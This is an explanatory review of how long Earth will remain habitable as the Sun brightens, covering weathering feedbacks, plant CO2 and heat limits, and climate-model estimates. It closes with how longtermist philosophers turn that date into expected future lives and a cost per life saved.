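# The remaining habitable lifetime of Earth as a cap on the long-term future

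## How a brightening Sun ends complex life, and the 1992 estimate

Earth's remaining habitable lifetime is how long the planet can continue to support a given kind of life, such as humans, land plants or microbes. The Sun grows about 10% brighter every billion years, and the extra sunlight will make Earth unlivable for plants and animals billions of years before the Sun dies. The usual estimate of the time left is one billion years, which goes back to *The life span of the biosphere revisited* (1992), by the earth scientists Ken Caldeira and James Kasting. *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan* (Zhu, Graham and Abbot, 2025) notes that most later studies reached similar figures. However, models from 2024 to 2026 mostly give land plants longer, roughly 1.4 to 1.9 billion years.

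Philosophers use the figure too. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermism holds that the effect on the far future is the most important feature of our actions. Longtermists often measure what is at stake by the expected number of future lives, which is the number of lives in each possible future, weighted by that future's probability and summed. If humanity never leaves Earth but survives as long as the planet is habitable, the number of future lives is the number of centuries left multiplied by the number of people who live in each. One billion years is ten million centuries, and two billion years would double the total.

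### Why the Sun brightens

The Sun shines by fusing hydrogen into helium in its core. Four hydrogen nuclei go into each helium nucleus, so the core has fewer particles for the same mass and exerts less pressure at a given temperature. Gravity squeezes the core until it is hot and dense enough to hold up the layers above it. Fusion then runs much faster, which more than makes up for the dwindling hydrogen, so the Sun brightens. Gough (2015), in *Some glimpses from helioseismology at the dynamics of the deep solar interior*, regards this as beyond challenge for anyone who accepts standard nuclear and gravitational physics. The Sun started its hydrogen-burning life at about 70% of its present brightness, according to the review *Setting the Stage* (2026).

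Climate modellers track the change with the relative solar constant, S/S0, which is the sunlight reaching Earth at some date divided by the sunlight reaching it today. Caldeira and Kasting used this formula:

S/S0 = 1 / (1 − 0.38 t / 4.55)

Here t is the time from now in billions of years, and 4.55 is roughly the Sun's present age in the same units. At t = 1, the fraction 0.38/4.55 is 0.084, so the Sun's luminosity is 1/0.916, or about 1.09, times its present value. At t = 2, it is 1/0.833, or about 1.20, times its present value. The brightening therefore speeds up slightly, from 9 percentage points in the first billion years to 11 in the second. Gough's approximation has the same form, but with 0.40 in place of 0.38. At the Sun's birth, the 1992 version gives 0.72 times the present luminosity, close to the 70% from the stellar models.

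The Sun's future brightening is about as settled as any prediction a billion years ahead can be. Estimates of when complex life will end differ almost entirely because of how they model Earth's response.

### The carbonate-silicate cycle

Nine percent more sunlight would do little harm by itself. A planet's radiating temperature rises only with the fourth root of the sunlight it absorbs, so Earth's would rise by about 6 °C. Water vapour would amplify this warming at the surface. The larger threat to plants comes from the carbonate-silicate cycle, the slow feedback that has stabilised Earth's temperature for most of its history.

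Volcanoes release CO2, a greenhouse gas, into the air. Some of it dissolves in rain, which reacts with silicate rock in a process called silicate weathering. This produces calcium and bicarbonate ions, which rivers carry to the sea. Marine organisms use them to build calcium carbonate shells, which settle on the seafloor, and sinking crustal plates carry the carbonate into the mantle. Heat and pressure there turn it back into silicate and release the CO2, which returns to the air through volcanoes. The cycle regulates CO2 on a timescale of about half a million years (Haqq-Misra and Wolf 2026, *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*). The Sun brightens much more slowly than that, so the cycle can keep pace.

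The loop acts as a thermostat because weathering speeds up with warmth. Walker, Hays and Kasting (1981) proposed the idea in *A Negative Feedback Mechanism for the Long-Term Stabilization of Earth's Surface Temperature* and supported it with measurements from the world's rivers. An arid river basin loses about a quarter of a tonne of dissolved silica per square kilometre each year, while very wet tropical mountains lose over 16 tonnes.

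Over millions of years, weathering has to remove CO2 as fast as volcanoes supply it. If the Sun brightens a little, the surface warms, weathering speeds up, and CO2 leaves the air faster than volcanoes replace it. The greenhouse effect then weakens, and the surface cools until weathering once more matches the volcanic supply. Because the Sun is still brighter, Earth ends up slightly warmer than before, with less CO2 in the air. Each further increase in sunlight repeats the process, so CO2 keeps falling.

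Walker and colleagues put numbers on this with a weathering law:

W/W0 = (P/P0)^0.3 × exp(ΔT / 13.7)

W is the global weathering rate, P the amount of CO2 in the air and ΔT the warming in kelvins; the subscript 0 marks present values. With the constant 13.7, weathering roughly doubles for every 9.5 K of warming. If volcanoes keep emitting CO2 at today's rate, W must equal W0, and the law reduces to P/P0 = exp(−ΔT / 4.11). An Earth 5 K warmer would settle at about 30% of its present CO2, and one 10 K warmer at about 9%.

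The 13.7 K figure, which later modellers relied on for decades, comes from laboratory experiments on feldspar, a common silicate mineral, in water at 100 to 200 °C, with a small allowance for the extra runoff in a warmer climate. Walker and colleagues checked the temperature part against the river data, but they could not check the CO2 part at natural levels, and they called the quantitative details speculative.

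### Starvation, heat and the loss of the oceans

CO2 starvation, the point at which the air holds too little CO2 for plants to grow, comes at different times for different plants. Most plants use C3 photosynthesis, and older studies put their limit at 150 parts per million (ppm). C4 plants, which include corn and sugar cane, concentrate CO2 around the enzyme that captures it and can manage on 10 ppm or less, so they would take over the land once C3 plants died out. They account for 18 to 30% of plant productivity today, according to *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (Graham, Halevy and Abbot, 2024).

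If CO2 does not run out first, land plants will die of heat. The overheating limit, the surface temperature above which they die, is 323 K (50 °C) in older studies and 338 K (65 °C) in some newer ones. Whether plants first run out of CO2 or overheat depends largely on the weathering law. If weathering responds strongly to warmth, Earth stays cool but plants run out of CO2, whereas a weak response leaves them enough CO2 to survive until the heat kills them.

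Earth could lose its oceans in two ways. In a moist greenhouse, at a surface temperature of around 350 K, large amounts of water vapour reach the upper atmosphere. Sunlight splits the vapour, the hydrogen escapes to space, and the oceans disappear over a very long time. In a runaway greenhouse, evaporation and warming reinforce each other until the oceans have evaporated. Either process ends all water-based life on the surface, including any that survived the earlier stages.

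Most of this literature defines Earth's habitable lifetime as that of land plants, because people and nearly all other animals depend on them for food, but microbes would last longer. In *Causes and timing of future biosphere extinctions*, Franck, Bounama and von Bloh (2006) modelled three groups of organisms separately. They found that complex multicellular life dies out in 0.8 to 1.2 billion years, simpler organisms whose cells have nuclei in 1.3 to 1.5 billion, and bacteria and similar organisms in about 1.6 billion. Haqq-Misra and Wolf cite work in which some single-celled communities survive near the poles and at high altitude for up to 2.8 billion years. The Sun's red giant phase, in which it swells and probably engulfs Earth, is about 5 billion years away, roughly five times the usual estimate of the habitable lifetime.

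### From 100 million years to 0.9 billion

The first estimate of how long plants had before they ran out of CO2 was only 100 million years. James Lovelock, best known for the Gaia hypothesis that living things help to regulate the planet's climate, made it with Whitfield in the 1982 paper *Life span of the biosphere*. They argued that this regulation was near the end of its range because CO2 had already fallen almost as low as it could go, so little was left to remove as the Sun brightened further. They calculated the time until CO2 fell to 150 ppm, the C3 limit, which they took as the end of the whole biosphere.

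The Sun brightens by only 0.8% in that time, but even that could matter. According to the greenhouse formulas of Walker and colleagues, holding the temperature steady against 0.8% more sunlight requires CO2 to drop by about half, from the pre-industrial 280 ppm to 140 ppm. The weak point in the 1982 estimate was the assumption that everything dies with the C3 plants.

Caldeira and Kasting removed that assumption and built a fuller model. Its climate half is an energy balance for the planet as a whole:

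(1 − α) S/4 = σ Teff⁴, and T = Teff + ΔT

The left side is the sunlight Earth absorbs. S is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere, the 4 averages it over a rotating sphere, and α is the albedo, the fraction that Earth reflects. The right side is the heat Earth radiates at an effective temperature Teff, with σ a physical constant. In this model, ΔT is the greenhouse warming, which raises Teff to the surface temperature T. With today's sunlight of 1,368 watts per square metre and an albedo of 0.30, Teff is 255 K. The greenhouse effect adds 33 K, bringing the surface to 288 K, or 15 °C.

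Both α and ΔT change as Earth warms. Caldeira and Kasting fitted curves for both to 143 runs of a more detailed single-column model of the atmosphere, covering surface temperatures from freezing to boiling. In those curves the albedo falls to about 0.25 at 323 K, so a warmer Earth also absorbs more of the light it receives.

The carbon half of the model is a descendant of the 1981 weathering law:

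F/F0 = (a/a0)^0.5 × exp((T − T0) / 13.7)

F is the weathering rate and a measures the acidity of water in the soil. Acidity depends on soil CO2, which roots and decay keep about ten times higher than the CO2 in the air. Plants therefore speed up the removal of the CO2 they need, and the removal slows as they decline. In the model, plant growth peaks at 25 °C and stops at 0 °C, at 50 °C, or when CO2 falls to 10 ppm, the C4 limit. *Reduction of biosphere life span as a consequence of geodynamics* (Franck, Block and colleagues, 2000) points out that Caldeira and Kasting held F at its present value throughout. For any future date, the solar formula gives S, and solving the two halves of the model together gives a single temperature and CO2 level.

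The table shows the resulting sequence. The C3 date comes from The Christian Science Monitor's report on the study, *Earth's CO2 Dilemma* (1993), and the boiling date comes from a report in Discover magazine (1993).

| Billions of years from now | S/S0 | Event in the 1992 model |
|---|---|---|
| at least 0.5 | 1.04 | C3 plants run short of CO2 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | CO2 reaches 10 ppm and C4 plants starve |
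| 1.5 | 1.14 | Surface temperature passes 323 K |
| 1.7 | 1.17 | Surface reaches the boiling point of water |
| 2.5 | 1.26 | The oceans are gone |

Warming is slow at first because the carbonate-silicate cycle removes CO2 from the air. Once the CO2 is nearly gone, the cycle can no longer limit the warming, so the surface heats up as the Sun brightens, and water vapour amplifies the effect. The surface takes 1.5 billion years to reach 50 °C, but only another 200 million to reach 100 °C. After the oceans are gone, no rain falls to weather the rock, so volcanic CO2 builds up again, and by 3 billion years from now Earth resembles Venus.

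The 1992 paper's abstract estimates that C4 plants can survive for at least another 0.9 to 1.5 billion years. The lower number applies if CO2 is the limit, and the higher if temperature is. The familiar "one billion years" is the lower number rounded up. Even specialists quote the result imprecisely, as in Franck and colleagues' 2006 paper, which gives it as 800 million years.

### What the model left out, and what came after

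The largest gap in the 1992 model is probably its treatment of clouds. Caldeira and Kasting fixed their effect at 14 watts per square metre, however hot the planet became. Clouds both reflect sunlight and trap heat, so changes in them could make the dates earlier or later, and a model that treats Earth as one average point cannot determine which. The model also leaves out evolution. It keeps plants at today's limits forever, although they would have hundreds of millions of years to adapt to less CO2 and more heat. If anything, this omission makes the estimate too short.

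The model also keeps continental area and the rate of seafloor spreading constant. Franck, Block and colleagues let the continents grow and the spreading slow, which exposes more rock to weathering and reduces the supply of volcanic CO2. In their model, plants ran out of CO2 sooner, in about 0.5 billion years. The 1992 model also has present-day life speeding up weathering only 1.56-fold, while field studies suggest at least tenfold. Lenton and von Bloh strengthened this effect in *Biotic feedback extends the life span of the biosphere* (2001). The decline of plants then slowed weathering much more, so CO2 lasted longer and complex life survived for another 0.8 to 1.2 billion years before it overheated.

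Graham and colleagues list ten estimates, published between 1999 and 2023, of how long land plants will survive, all between 0.5 and 1.3 billion years. The plants die of CO2 starvation in seven of them and of overheating in the other three. These estimates are far from independent. Seven of the ten use the same value, 13.7 K, in the weathering law. Most also use the 1992 climate model or close relatives of it, which Haqq-Misra and Wolf trace to a common line of models by Kasting and co-workers. If those models exaggerate the warming from a brighter Sun, or if 13.7 K is wrong, most of the estimates are wrong together. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence for one billion years than agreement among ten independent estimates would be.

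## Carbon-cycle and climate models since 1992

Modellers have improved on the 1992 estimate in two ways. Some have rebuilt the carbon cycle with better data on weathering and plants, but kept a crude climate model that treats Earth as one average point. Others have used three-dimensional climate models, which compute temperature, winds, water vapour and clouds across latitude, longitude and height. These models take so much computing that modellers set the CO2 level by hand and let the simulated climate settle in response. Both approaches have produced lifetimes for land plants longer than 0.9 billion years, but for different reasons.

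### How strongly weathering responds to warmth

The largest change on the carbon side came from Graham and colleagues, who used this version of the 1981 weathering law:

W/W0 = exp((T − T0) / Te) × (p/p0)^β

Here p is the amount of CO2 in the soil instead of the air, and T is the surface temperature. Te is the warming that multiplies the weathering rate by e, or about 2.7, so a smaller Te means that weathering responds more strongly to warming. The exponent β sets how strongly weathering responds to CO2. Doubling the soil CO2 speeds up weathering by 19% if β is 0.25 and by 33% if β is 0.41.

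The 1992 model is equivalent to using a Te of 13.7 K and a β of 0.25. In 2017 Krissansen-Totton and Catling fitted both numbers to evidence of past climates and got median values of 31 K and 0.41. When Graham and colleagues ran their model with each pair, land plants lasted 1.3 billion years with the 1992 values and 1.8 billion with the fitted ones. The first figure is higher than the 0.9 billion years originally found in 1992 because the new model lets C4 plants survive down to 2.9 ppm of CO2. With the old limit of 10 ppm, the new model gives 0.9 billion years with the 1992 values and 1.8 billion with the fitted ones.

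Setting W equal to W0, as before, shows why the two numbers matter so much:

p/p0 = exp(−(T − T0) / (β × Te))

How far soil CO2 falls for a given warming now depends only on the product of β and Te, which is 3.4 K for the 1992 values and 12.7 K for the fitted ones. On an Earth 10 K warmer than today, soil CO2 would fall to about 5% of its present level with the 1992 values, but only to about 46% with the fitted ones.

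The lifetime is longest, at 1.86 billion years, when the product is 7.3 K, the value at which the cause of plant death switches from starvation to overheating. It falls to 1.66 billion years at the weak-weathering end of the plausible range, where plants overheat, but to only 0.55 billion years at the strong-weathering end, where they starve.

As in the 1992 model, weathering slows when plants decline, which delays their starvation. Graham and colleagues calculate soil CO2 from plant growth and the CO2 in the air, and with their numbers the formula comes to:

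p/p0 = 0.9 N + 0.1 (c/c0)

N is plant growth relative to today and c is the CO2 in the air. Without plants, soil CO2 would fall to a tenth of its present level even if the amount in the air stayed the same.

In the run with the fitted values, C3 plants die out after 0.8 billion years and C4 plants begin to decline. By 1.1 billion years, weathering has slowed so much that CO2 starts to rise. It keeps rising until 1.6 billion years from now, when the surface passes 327 K (54 °C) and the heat speeds up weathering enough to lower CO2 again. Plants die of heat before CO2 falls low enough to starve them. With the 1992 values, the decline of plants also slows weathering, but slight warming is enough to make up for this, so CO2 never stops falling.

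The evidence for a weak response to warmth is good but not conclusive. Graham and colleagues cite several studies from 2014 to 2023, based on past climates, field observations and theory, that support a Te of 30 to 40 K. However, a 2022 study of chemically altered clays points to about 12 K. The value of β is even less certain. Researchers have studied it less, and the data are consistent with anything from 0.2 to 0.9. Even if Te is only about 12 K, a β of 0.9 would give a product of about 11 K, and plants would still overheat instead of starving.

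In the 2000 model by Franck and colleagues, growing continents and weakening volcanoes made land plants run out of CO2 sooner. If weathering is weak and heat is the main threat instead, the same changes lengthen the lifetime of land plants, because less CO2 keeps Earth cooler.

### How little CO2 and how much heat plants can stand

Graham and colleagues also replaced both traditional plant limits. The 2.9 ppm figure comes from a standard model of C4 photosynthesis, as the level at which a leaf takes in as much CO2 as it releases. Measured levels range from roughly 0 to 10 ppm, depending on the species, and several known plants survive on less than 2.9 ppm. The old limit of 10 ppm was therefore at the pessimistic end of that range.

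The old overheating limit of 323 K (50 °C) looks too low as well. *Tidestromia oblongifolia*, a plant that thrives in Death Valley's summers, photosynthesises fastest at 320 K and almost as fast at 323 K. Extrapolating from its measured rates suggests it could photosynthesise at up to about 336 K. A shrub in the Negev desert photosynthesises at up to 333 K.

The new limit of 338 K (65 °C) is based on *Dichanthelium lanuginosum*, a grass that grows on geothermally heated ground. It stayed healthy for weeks with its roots at 338 K for ten hours a day, but only with the help of a fungus that carried a particular virus. The same fungus made tomatoes, watermelons and wheat more heat-tolerant.

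The evidence for the 338 K limit is weaker than the evidence for the 2.9 ppm limit. Heating only a plant's roots for part of the day is a milder test than keeping the whole plant in air at 338 K, and in many plants the enzymes that keep photosynthesis running break down below 323 K. But hot-spring bacteria with the same basic photosynthetic machinery work at 347 K, so the chemistry can work above 338 K. The limit also applies to the global average temperature, and plants near the poles or on mountains would have cooler air. Using either of the old limits instead would shorten the estimated lifetime by a few hundred million years.

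Evolution could move both limits. C4 photosynthesis has arisen independently at least 62 times, and it is only about 24 to 35 million years old. Plants have more than fifty times that long left to adapt, but no adaptation would save them once the oceans were gone.

### Seafloor rock and uneven volcanoes

Graham and colleagues counted only the weathering of rock on land. Seawater also weathers the basalt of the ocean floor, which removes CO2 too, and Zhu and colleagues added this process to the same model. The results barely change if seafloor weathering responds only weakly to warmth. If it responds strongly, with a Te (the warming that multiplies the weathering rate by e) of 9 K against 31 K on land, land plants last about 1.5 billion years, roughly 300 million fewer, and die from lack of CO2 instead of heat.

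In that strong case, the seafloor starts with only 7.5% as much weathering as the land, but 30 K of warming would speed up seafloor weathering nearly thirtyfold and land weathering less than threefold. Seafloor weathering also does not depend on roots and soil, so it continues when plants decline, and the late recovery in CO2 disappears. The data barely constrain either the seafloor's present share of weathering or its response to warmth, so it remains unclear which case is closer to the truth.

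Volcanoes add a different risk because their CO2 output varies over hundreds of millions of years. Zhu and colleagues varied it randomly around today's average, with a pull back towards that average, and ran the strong-seafloor case 10,000 times for each of six settings. Plants died out within 0.8 billion years in fewer than 1% of the runs with small swings and in 84% of the runs with swings ten times larger. The 84% figure is probably too pessimistic, because at that setting the simulated volcanoes often shut down almost completely.

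The intermediate setting best matches reconstructions of the past billion years, and a sizable share of its runs ended early. Zhu and colleagues conclude that for realistic swings, the chance of plants lasting less than 1 billion years is below 50%. This is less reassuring than their title suggests, although it applies to a case that already assumes a strong seafloor response. A steady decline in volcanic activity as Earth's interior cools matters less, shortening plants' survival by at most 100 million years.

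### When the oceans go

All these results depend on a climate model similar to the one from 1992, and in them land plants die out at temperatures where Earth might already be losing its oceans. Three-dimensional models are the best tool for finding out when that happens, but their estimates differ by about a billion years.

In *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*, Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013) used a climate model from the Laboratoire de Météorologie Dynamique (LMD) in Paris to simulate Earth under increasing sunlight. They raised the sunlight in steps from today's global average of 341 watts per square metre, while holding CO2 near its present level. Above 375 watts, an increase of about 10%, the climate never reached equilibrium and a runaway greenhouse began. The Sun will be that bright in about 1.1 billion years.

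A runaway greenhouse effect can start because a wet atmosphere can radiate only a limited amount of heat. Once the air holds enough water vapour to block infrared light, only its upper layers radiate to space, and they emit at most 282 watts per square metre, however hot the surface becomes. If Earth absorbs more than that, it keeps warming until the oceans have evaporated.

Single-column models treat the air as saturated with vapour everywhere. *Under the bright lights of an aging sun* (Gronstal, 2014) reports that some of them put the runaway greenhouse at only 6% more sunlight, or 650 million years from now. Real air rises in the tropics, rains out its water and sinks over the subtropics, where the dry air lets more heat escape than saturated air would. In the LMD model, these dry regions spread and dry out further as the Sun brightens, which delays the runaway.

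Clouds, by contrast, amplify warming in the LMD model. As the model warms, they form higher up, where they trap more energy as heat than they reflect as sunlight. When Leconte and colleagues removed the effects of changing clouds and ice from a simplified version, the runaway did not begin until sunlight exceeded about 400 watts per square metre.

Wolf and Toon (2015), in *The evolution of habitable climates under the brightening sun*, used a modified American climate model and found Earth's climate to be much more resilient. With up to 10% more sunlight, the average temperature stayed below 310 K. At 12.5% more, which the Sun would reach in 1.3 billion years according to the 1992 solar formula, it jumped above 330 K. Water vapour had blocked the last band of infrared light through which the surface could cool directly to space. It also absorbed so much sunlight that the air just above the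 ground warmed and convection there stopped.

After the jump, the climate stabilized again and warmed gradually. The oceans did not begin to escape at a significant rate until sunlight had increased by 19%, about 1.9 billion years from now, and there was still no runaway at 21%, about 2.1 billion years from now. The oceans' loss lags the jump because the rate of escape rises steeply with temperature. *Constraints on Climate and Habitability for Earth-like Exoplanets* (Wolf, Shields and colleagues, 2017) finds that an ocean like Earth's takes about 8 billion years to escape at 350 K, 1 billion at 355 K and a few hundred million at 360 K.

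The two models differ well before either limit. Graham and colleagues point out that with 10% more sunlight and nearly the same CO2, the LMD model gives an average temperature of about 335 K and the American one 307 K. The models also differ on how Earth loses its oceans. In the LMD model, the upper atmosphere stays so cold and dry that little water can escape to space before the runaway greenhouse begins, so there is no moist greenhouse.

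Nobody has established the cause. Wolf and colleagues list three possibilities: clouds, convection and how each model calculates the passage of light and heat through moist air. Clouds are a strong candidate. In the American model, a high cloud deck forms after the jump and helps to steady the climate, whereas in the LMD model, cloud changes add to the warming. They still did so when Leconte and colleagues varied the cloud particle size they assumed.

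A German model, ECHAM, falls between the two. Like the American model, it has a stable moist greenhouse, but it warms faster as sunlight increases. *Inner Edge of Habitable Zones for Earth-sized Planets* (2019) extends the high end of the range with a fourth model, in which planets with less than 40% land do not enter a runaway greenhouse until they receive about 30% more sunlight than Earth does today. Earth will not receive that much for about 2.8 billion years.

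### Two limiting cases in three dimensions

Haqq-Misra and Wolf were the first to use a three-dimensional model to map Earth's future under both rising sunlight and falling CO2. They ran 29 simulations with ExoCAM, a descendant of the model Wolf and Toon used. In each, they held sunlight and CO2 fixed and ran the model for 70 simulated years, until the climate had settled.

The model has no carbon cycle, so the simulations cover two extremes. In the weak-weathering case, CO2 stays at 400 ppm and Earth undergoes the full warming from the brightening Sun. In the strong-weathering case, weathering removes just enough CO2 to keep the surface at today's 288 K. The table lists the simulations for each case.

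| Billions of years from now | S/S0 | Weak weathering: temperature at 400 ppm | Strong weathering: CO2 that keeps Earth near 288 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 288 K | 400 ppm |
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 296 K | 135 ppm |
| 1.0 | 1.09 | 301 K | 34 ppm |
| 1.5 | 1.14 | 309 K | 6 ppm |
| 2.0 | 1.20 | 348 K | 0.45 ppm |

With strong weathering, CO2 falls to 10 ppm after 1.35 billion years, to 2.9 ppm after 1.64 billion and to 1 ppm after 1.84 billion. With weak weathering, the surface passes 323 K after 1.68 billion years and 338 K after 1.87 billion. Even under the old limits of 10 ppm and 323 K, plants survive longer than the 0.9 and 1.5 billion years calculated in 1992, mainly because the 1992 climate model warms more for the same increase in sunlight. With less warming, CO2 doesn't have to fall as far to keep the surface at 288 K, and the Earth takes longer to overheat.

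The overheating dates are less precise than they look. Both match a straight line drawn between the simulations at 1.5 and 2.0 billion years, over which the temperature rises by 39 K. If most of that rise comes in a sudden jump like the one Wolf and Toon found, Earth would pass 323 K and 338 K at nearly the same time, somewhere in that half-billion years. The timing of the jump also depends on the version of the model. The 2015 simulations put Earth at 332 K with 12.5% more sunlight, but the new ones put it at 309 K with 14% more.

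Land plants could survive longer than the 1.87 billion years that Haqq-Misra and Wolf present as roughly the maximum. One of their simulations, for 2.0 billion years from now, has 11 ppm of CO2 and an average temperature of 300 K. Land plants could live in those conditions even under the old limits of 10 ppm and 323 K. If weathering happened to remove CO2 at a moderate pace, plants could therefore survive longer than under either extreme.

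If weathering is weak, heat would endanger people much sooner than plants. Astrobiologists call a planet habitable if it has liquid water on its surface, but Wolf told Gronstal that such a planet can still have a climate unfriendly to humans. In Wolf and Toon's 2014 work, Earth keeps its oceans for at least 1.5 billion years, but by then its average temperature exceeds 38 °C, and Wolf expected that any surviving humans would have to move towards the poles. Wolf and colleagues cite an estimate that most of today's population would face long spells of lethal heat once the global average reached 300 K (about 27 °C). The new simulations reach that temperature in about 0.9 billion years with CO2 at 400 ppm, but never reach it with strong weathering.

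The 1 ppm limit behind the 1.84 billion year figure is tentative, as Haqq-Misra and Wolf say. It relies partly on plants such as cacti and agaves, which take in CO2 at night and store it for use by day. Some of them also recycle the CO2 they breathe out, so they need little from the air. However, nobody has measured well enough how these plants respond to very low CO2 and high heat together. The limit also relies on water plants that can use bicarbonate dissolved in the sea, which would not help life on land. For land plants under strong weathering, the better-supported figure is 1.64 billion years, which uses a limit of 2.9 ppm.

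No study has yet run a full carbon cycle inside a three-dimensional climate model over this span. Such a model would have to calculate where rain falls on fresh rock, since weathering depends on rainfall and the position of the continents as well as average temperature. It would also need to simulate how plants spread, retreat and change the soil as the climate shifts. For now, carbon-cycle models calculate CO2 levels using a climate that is probably too warm, while three-dimensional models simulate the climate at CO2 levels that Earth may never have.

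## How longtermists turn the figure into numbers of people and value

Longtermists rarely need the details of weathering or clouds. They take the number of years left on Earth and put it into a short calculation:

expected future lives = centuries left × lives per century × probability of lasting that long

Earth science supplies only the first factor. The other two are educated guesses, and they are far more uncertain than the date.

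### From a billion years to $400 per life

The billion-year figure appeared in philosophy before the 1992 model. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. He thought the second was much worse, because Earth would stay habitable for at least another billion years and human extinction would leave those years without civilisation. Two years earlier, Lovelock and Whitfield had estimated that plants would survive for only another 100 million years.

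Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), turned Parfit's figure of a billion years into a number of people. He assumed that Earth could sustain at least one billion people at a time, about an eighth of today's population. A billion people for a billion years makes 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of roughly 100 years each. Bostrom included no probability of survival, so 10^16 is the potential number of lives rather than the expected number. He then valued a cut in extinction risk of one millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million, at 100 million lives (10^16 × 10^-8).

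Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, added the missing probability. They assumed ten billion people in each century and a 0.1% chance that humanity survives until Earth becomes uninhabitable:

10^7 centuries × 10^10 lives per century × 0.001 = 10^14 expected lives

That is 100 trillion people, more than 10,000 times the number alive today. They meant 0.1% to be a cautious figure, since anything lower would require more than 99.9% confidence that humanity won't last that long. The calculation also leaves out every future in which humanity survives for only part of that time.

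Converting a number of people into an amount of value requires some moral premises. Greaves and colleagues argue that a benefit matters equally whenever it occurs, so saving two people from torture in a hundred years is better than saving one person in ten years. If each year instead counted for 0.1% less than the year before, the entire future at a steady population would be worth only about as much as 1,000 years at today's value, whether Earth stayed habitable for one billion years or two. The calculation also assumes that adding people with good lives makes the world better. Greaves and colleagues accept that extinction would not be so bad on some moral views, which value improving lives but not creating them.

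Their worked example is a system for deflecting asteroids. They use Matheny's 2007 estimate that spending $20 billion on such a system would halve the chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity this century, from one in a million to one in two million. Multiplying 10^14 lives by that reduction of one in two million gives 50 million lives, at a cost of $400 each.

### How much the date matters

All else equal, the cost per life is inversely proportional to the number of years left. The table repeats the asteroid calculation for other dates.

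| Years left | Where the date comes from | Expected lives | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | The 1982 estimate for C3 plants | 1 × 10^13 | $4,000 |
| 500 million | Earliest shortage of CO2 for C3 plants in the 1992 model | 5 × 10^13 | $800 |
| 1 billion | The usual estimate | 1 × 10^14 | $400 |
| 1.86 billion | Longest lifetime for land plants in the 2024 carbon-cycle model | 1.86 × 10^14 | $215 |

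Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, compare such projects with handing out malaria bednets, which saves a life for about $4,000. On these inputs, the asteroid system would only match the bednets if Lovelock and Whitfield had been right about the date, and would do better at any later date. The scientific debate since 1992 has changed the cost per life saved by a factor of about four.

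The other factors have much wider ranges. Lowering the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.01% also raises the cost to $4,000. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, cites estimates of how many people Earth can sustain that run from two billion into the trillions. The table is also too favorable to the later dates, because it keeps the chance of survival at 0.1% throughout, and humanity must be less likely to last 1.86 billion years than one billion.

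### Where the philosophers' dates come from

Most longtermists use either one billion or 500 million years. Toby Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* gives roughly one billion years as one kind of upper bound on how long humanity can last, though not a hard limit, because people could move to other stars. Greaves and colleagues also use one billion, which they take from a 2008 chapter by the astrophysicist Fred Adams.

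Greaves and MacAskill cite Adams for the same figure, but in their introduction they instead cite Wolf and Toon's 2015 climate simulations for the claim that people could live on Earth for another billion years. Wolf and Toon's own estimate is about 1.3 billion years, based on the physical limits of the human body. The simulated climate also jumps suddenly at that date. The estimate appears in the body of their paper, and William MacAskill quotes it in the *End Notes* to What We Owe The Future, his 2022 book on longtermism. The paper's abstract gives its limits as percentages of extra sunlight and sets no date for people.

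Greaves and MacAskill's source supports a longer period than they claim, so their error is on the cautious side. With 1.3 billion years, the asteroid system would save a life for about $310. But that limit considers only heat, and people also need food. Wheat, rice and most other crops are C3 plants, which die out after 0.8 billion years in the main run of the 2024 carbon-cycle model. People would then depend on C4 crops such as corn, or on growing food in air enriched with CO2.

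The figure has also stayed at one billion years while its meaning changed. The 2019 version of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* gave it as the time until the Sun sterilises Earth, with no source in that passage. Sterilising Earth would mean killing all microbes, some of which could last up to 2.8 billion years. The 2021 version made the figure a limit for humans and cited Wolf and Toon. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, also cites Wolf and Toon for one billion years, but as the time until Earth becomes uninhabitable, without saying for whom.

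MacAskill's book uses about 500 million years, even though its notes quote 1.3 billion. He explains that he wanted a conservative number because nobody knows when plants will run out of CO2, when the oceans will evaporate, or which will end human life first. The lower number matches the 1992 date for C3 plants, which the notes also cite. To convey the scale, MacAskill fills a few pages with icons of people. Wolfendale's review of the book, *The Weight of Forever*, reports that Earth's projected population over 500 million years would take 20,000 such pages. One billion years would take 40,000.

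Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, also uses 500 million years, as roughly the earliest date at which Earth might become uninhabitable, but gives no source. He chose the figure to make the case for longtermism harder to establish. He also notes that it is conservative only as an estimate of how long civilisation could last, and may be very optimistic as an estimate of how long it will last.

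Tarsney's model for a humanity that never leaves Earth shows when the choice of date matters. It values $1 million spent on preventing extinction as:

value = p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt, from t = 0 to T

Here p is how much the money raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years, which Tarsney sets at 2 × 10^−14. The variable v is the value civilisation produces each year, taken as six billion years of healthy life, and T is the date when Earth becomes uninhabitable. The variable r is the rate of later events that would cancel the benefit, such as another catastrophe that kills everyone. For comparison, Tarsney assumes that $1 million spent on public health buys 10,000 years of healthy life.

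If r is zero, preventing extinction is worth six times as much as public health when T is 500 million years, and the two are equal when T is about 83 million. If r is above 1.2 × 10^−8 a year, or about one event that cancels the benefit every 83 million years, public health is worth more. Changing T to 5 billion years, when the Sun runs out of hydrogen in its core, barely changes that threshold, because something else would probably have cancelled the benefit long before either date. In this model, Earth's habitable lifetime for humans makes much difference only to someone who expects such events less than about once in 100 million years.

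### When the largest future takes over

Greaves and MacAskill mention the billion years but don't use it in their main estimates. They rely on Newberry, who gives an Earth-bound humanity one million years, a typical lifespan for a mammal species. Newberry treats this figure as a compromise. Human-made dangers could shorten humanity's lifespan to almost nothing, while better protection could extend it by hundreds of millions of years, perhaps until the biosphere ends. Because the possible gain is so much larger than the possible loss, Newberry considers one million years a conservative average.

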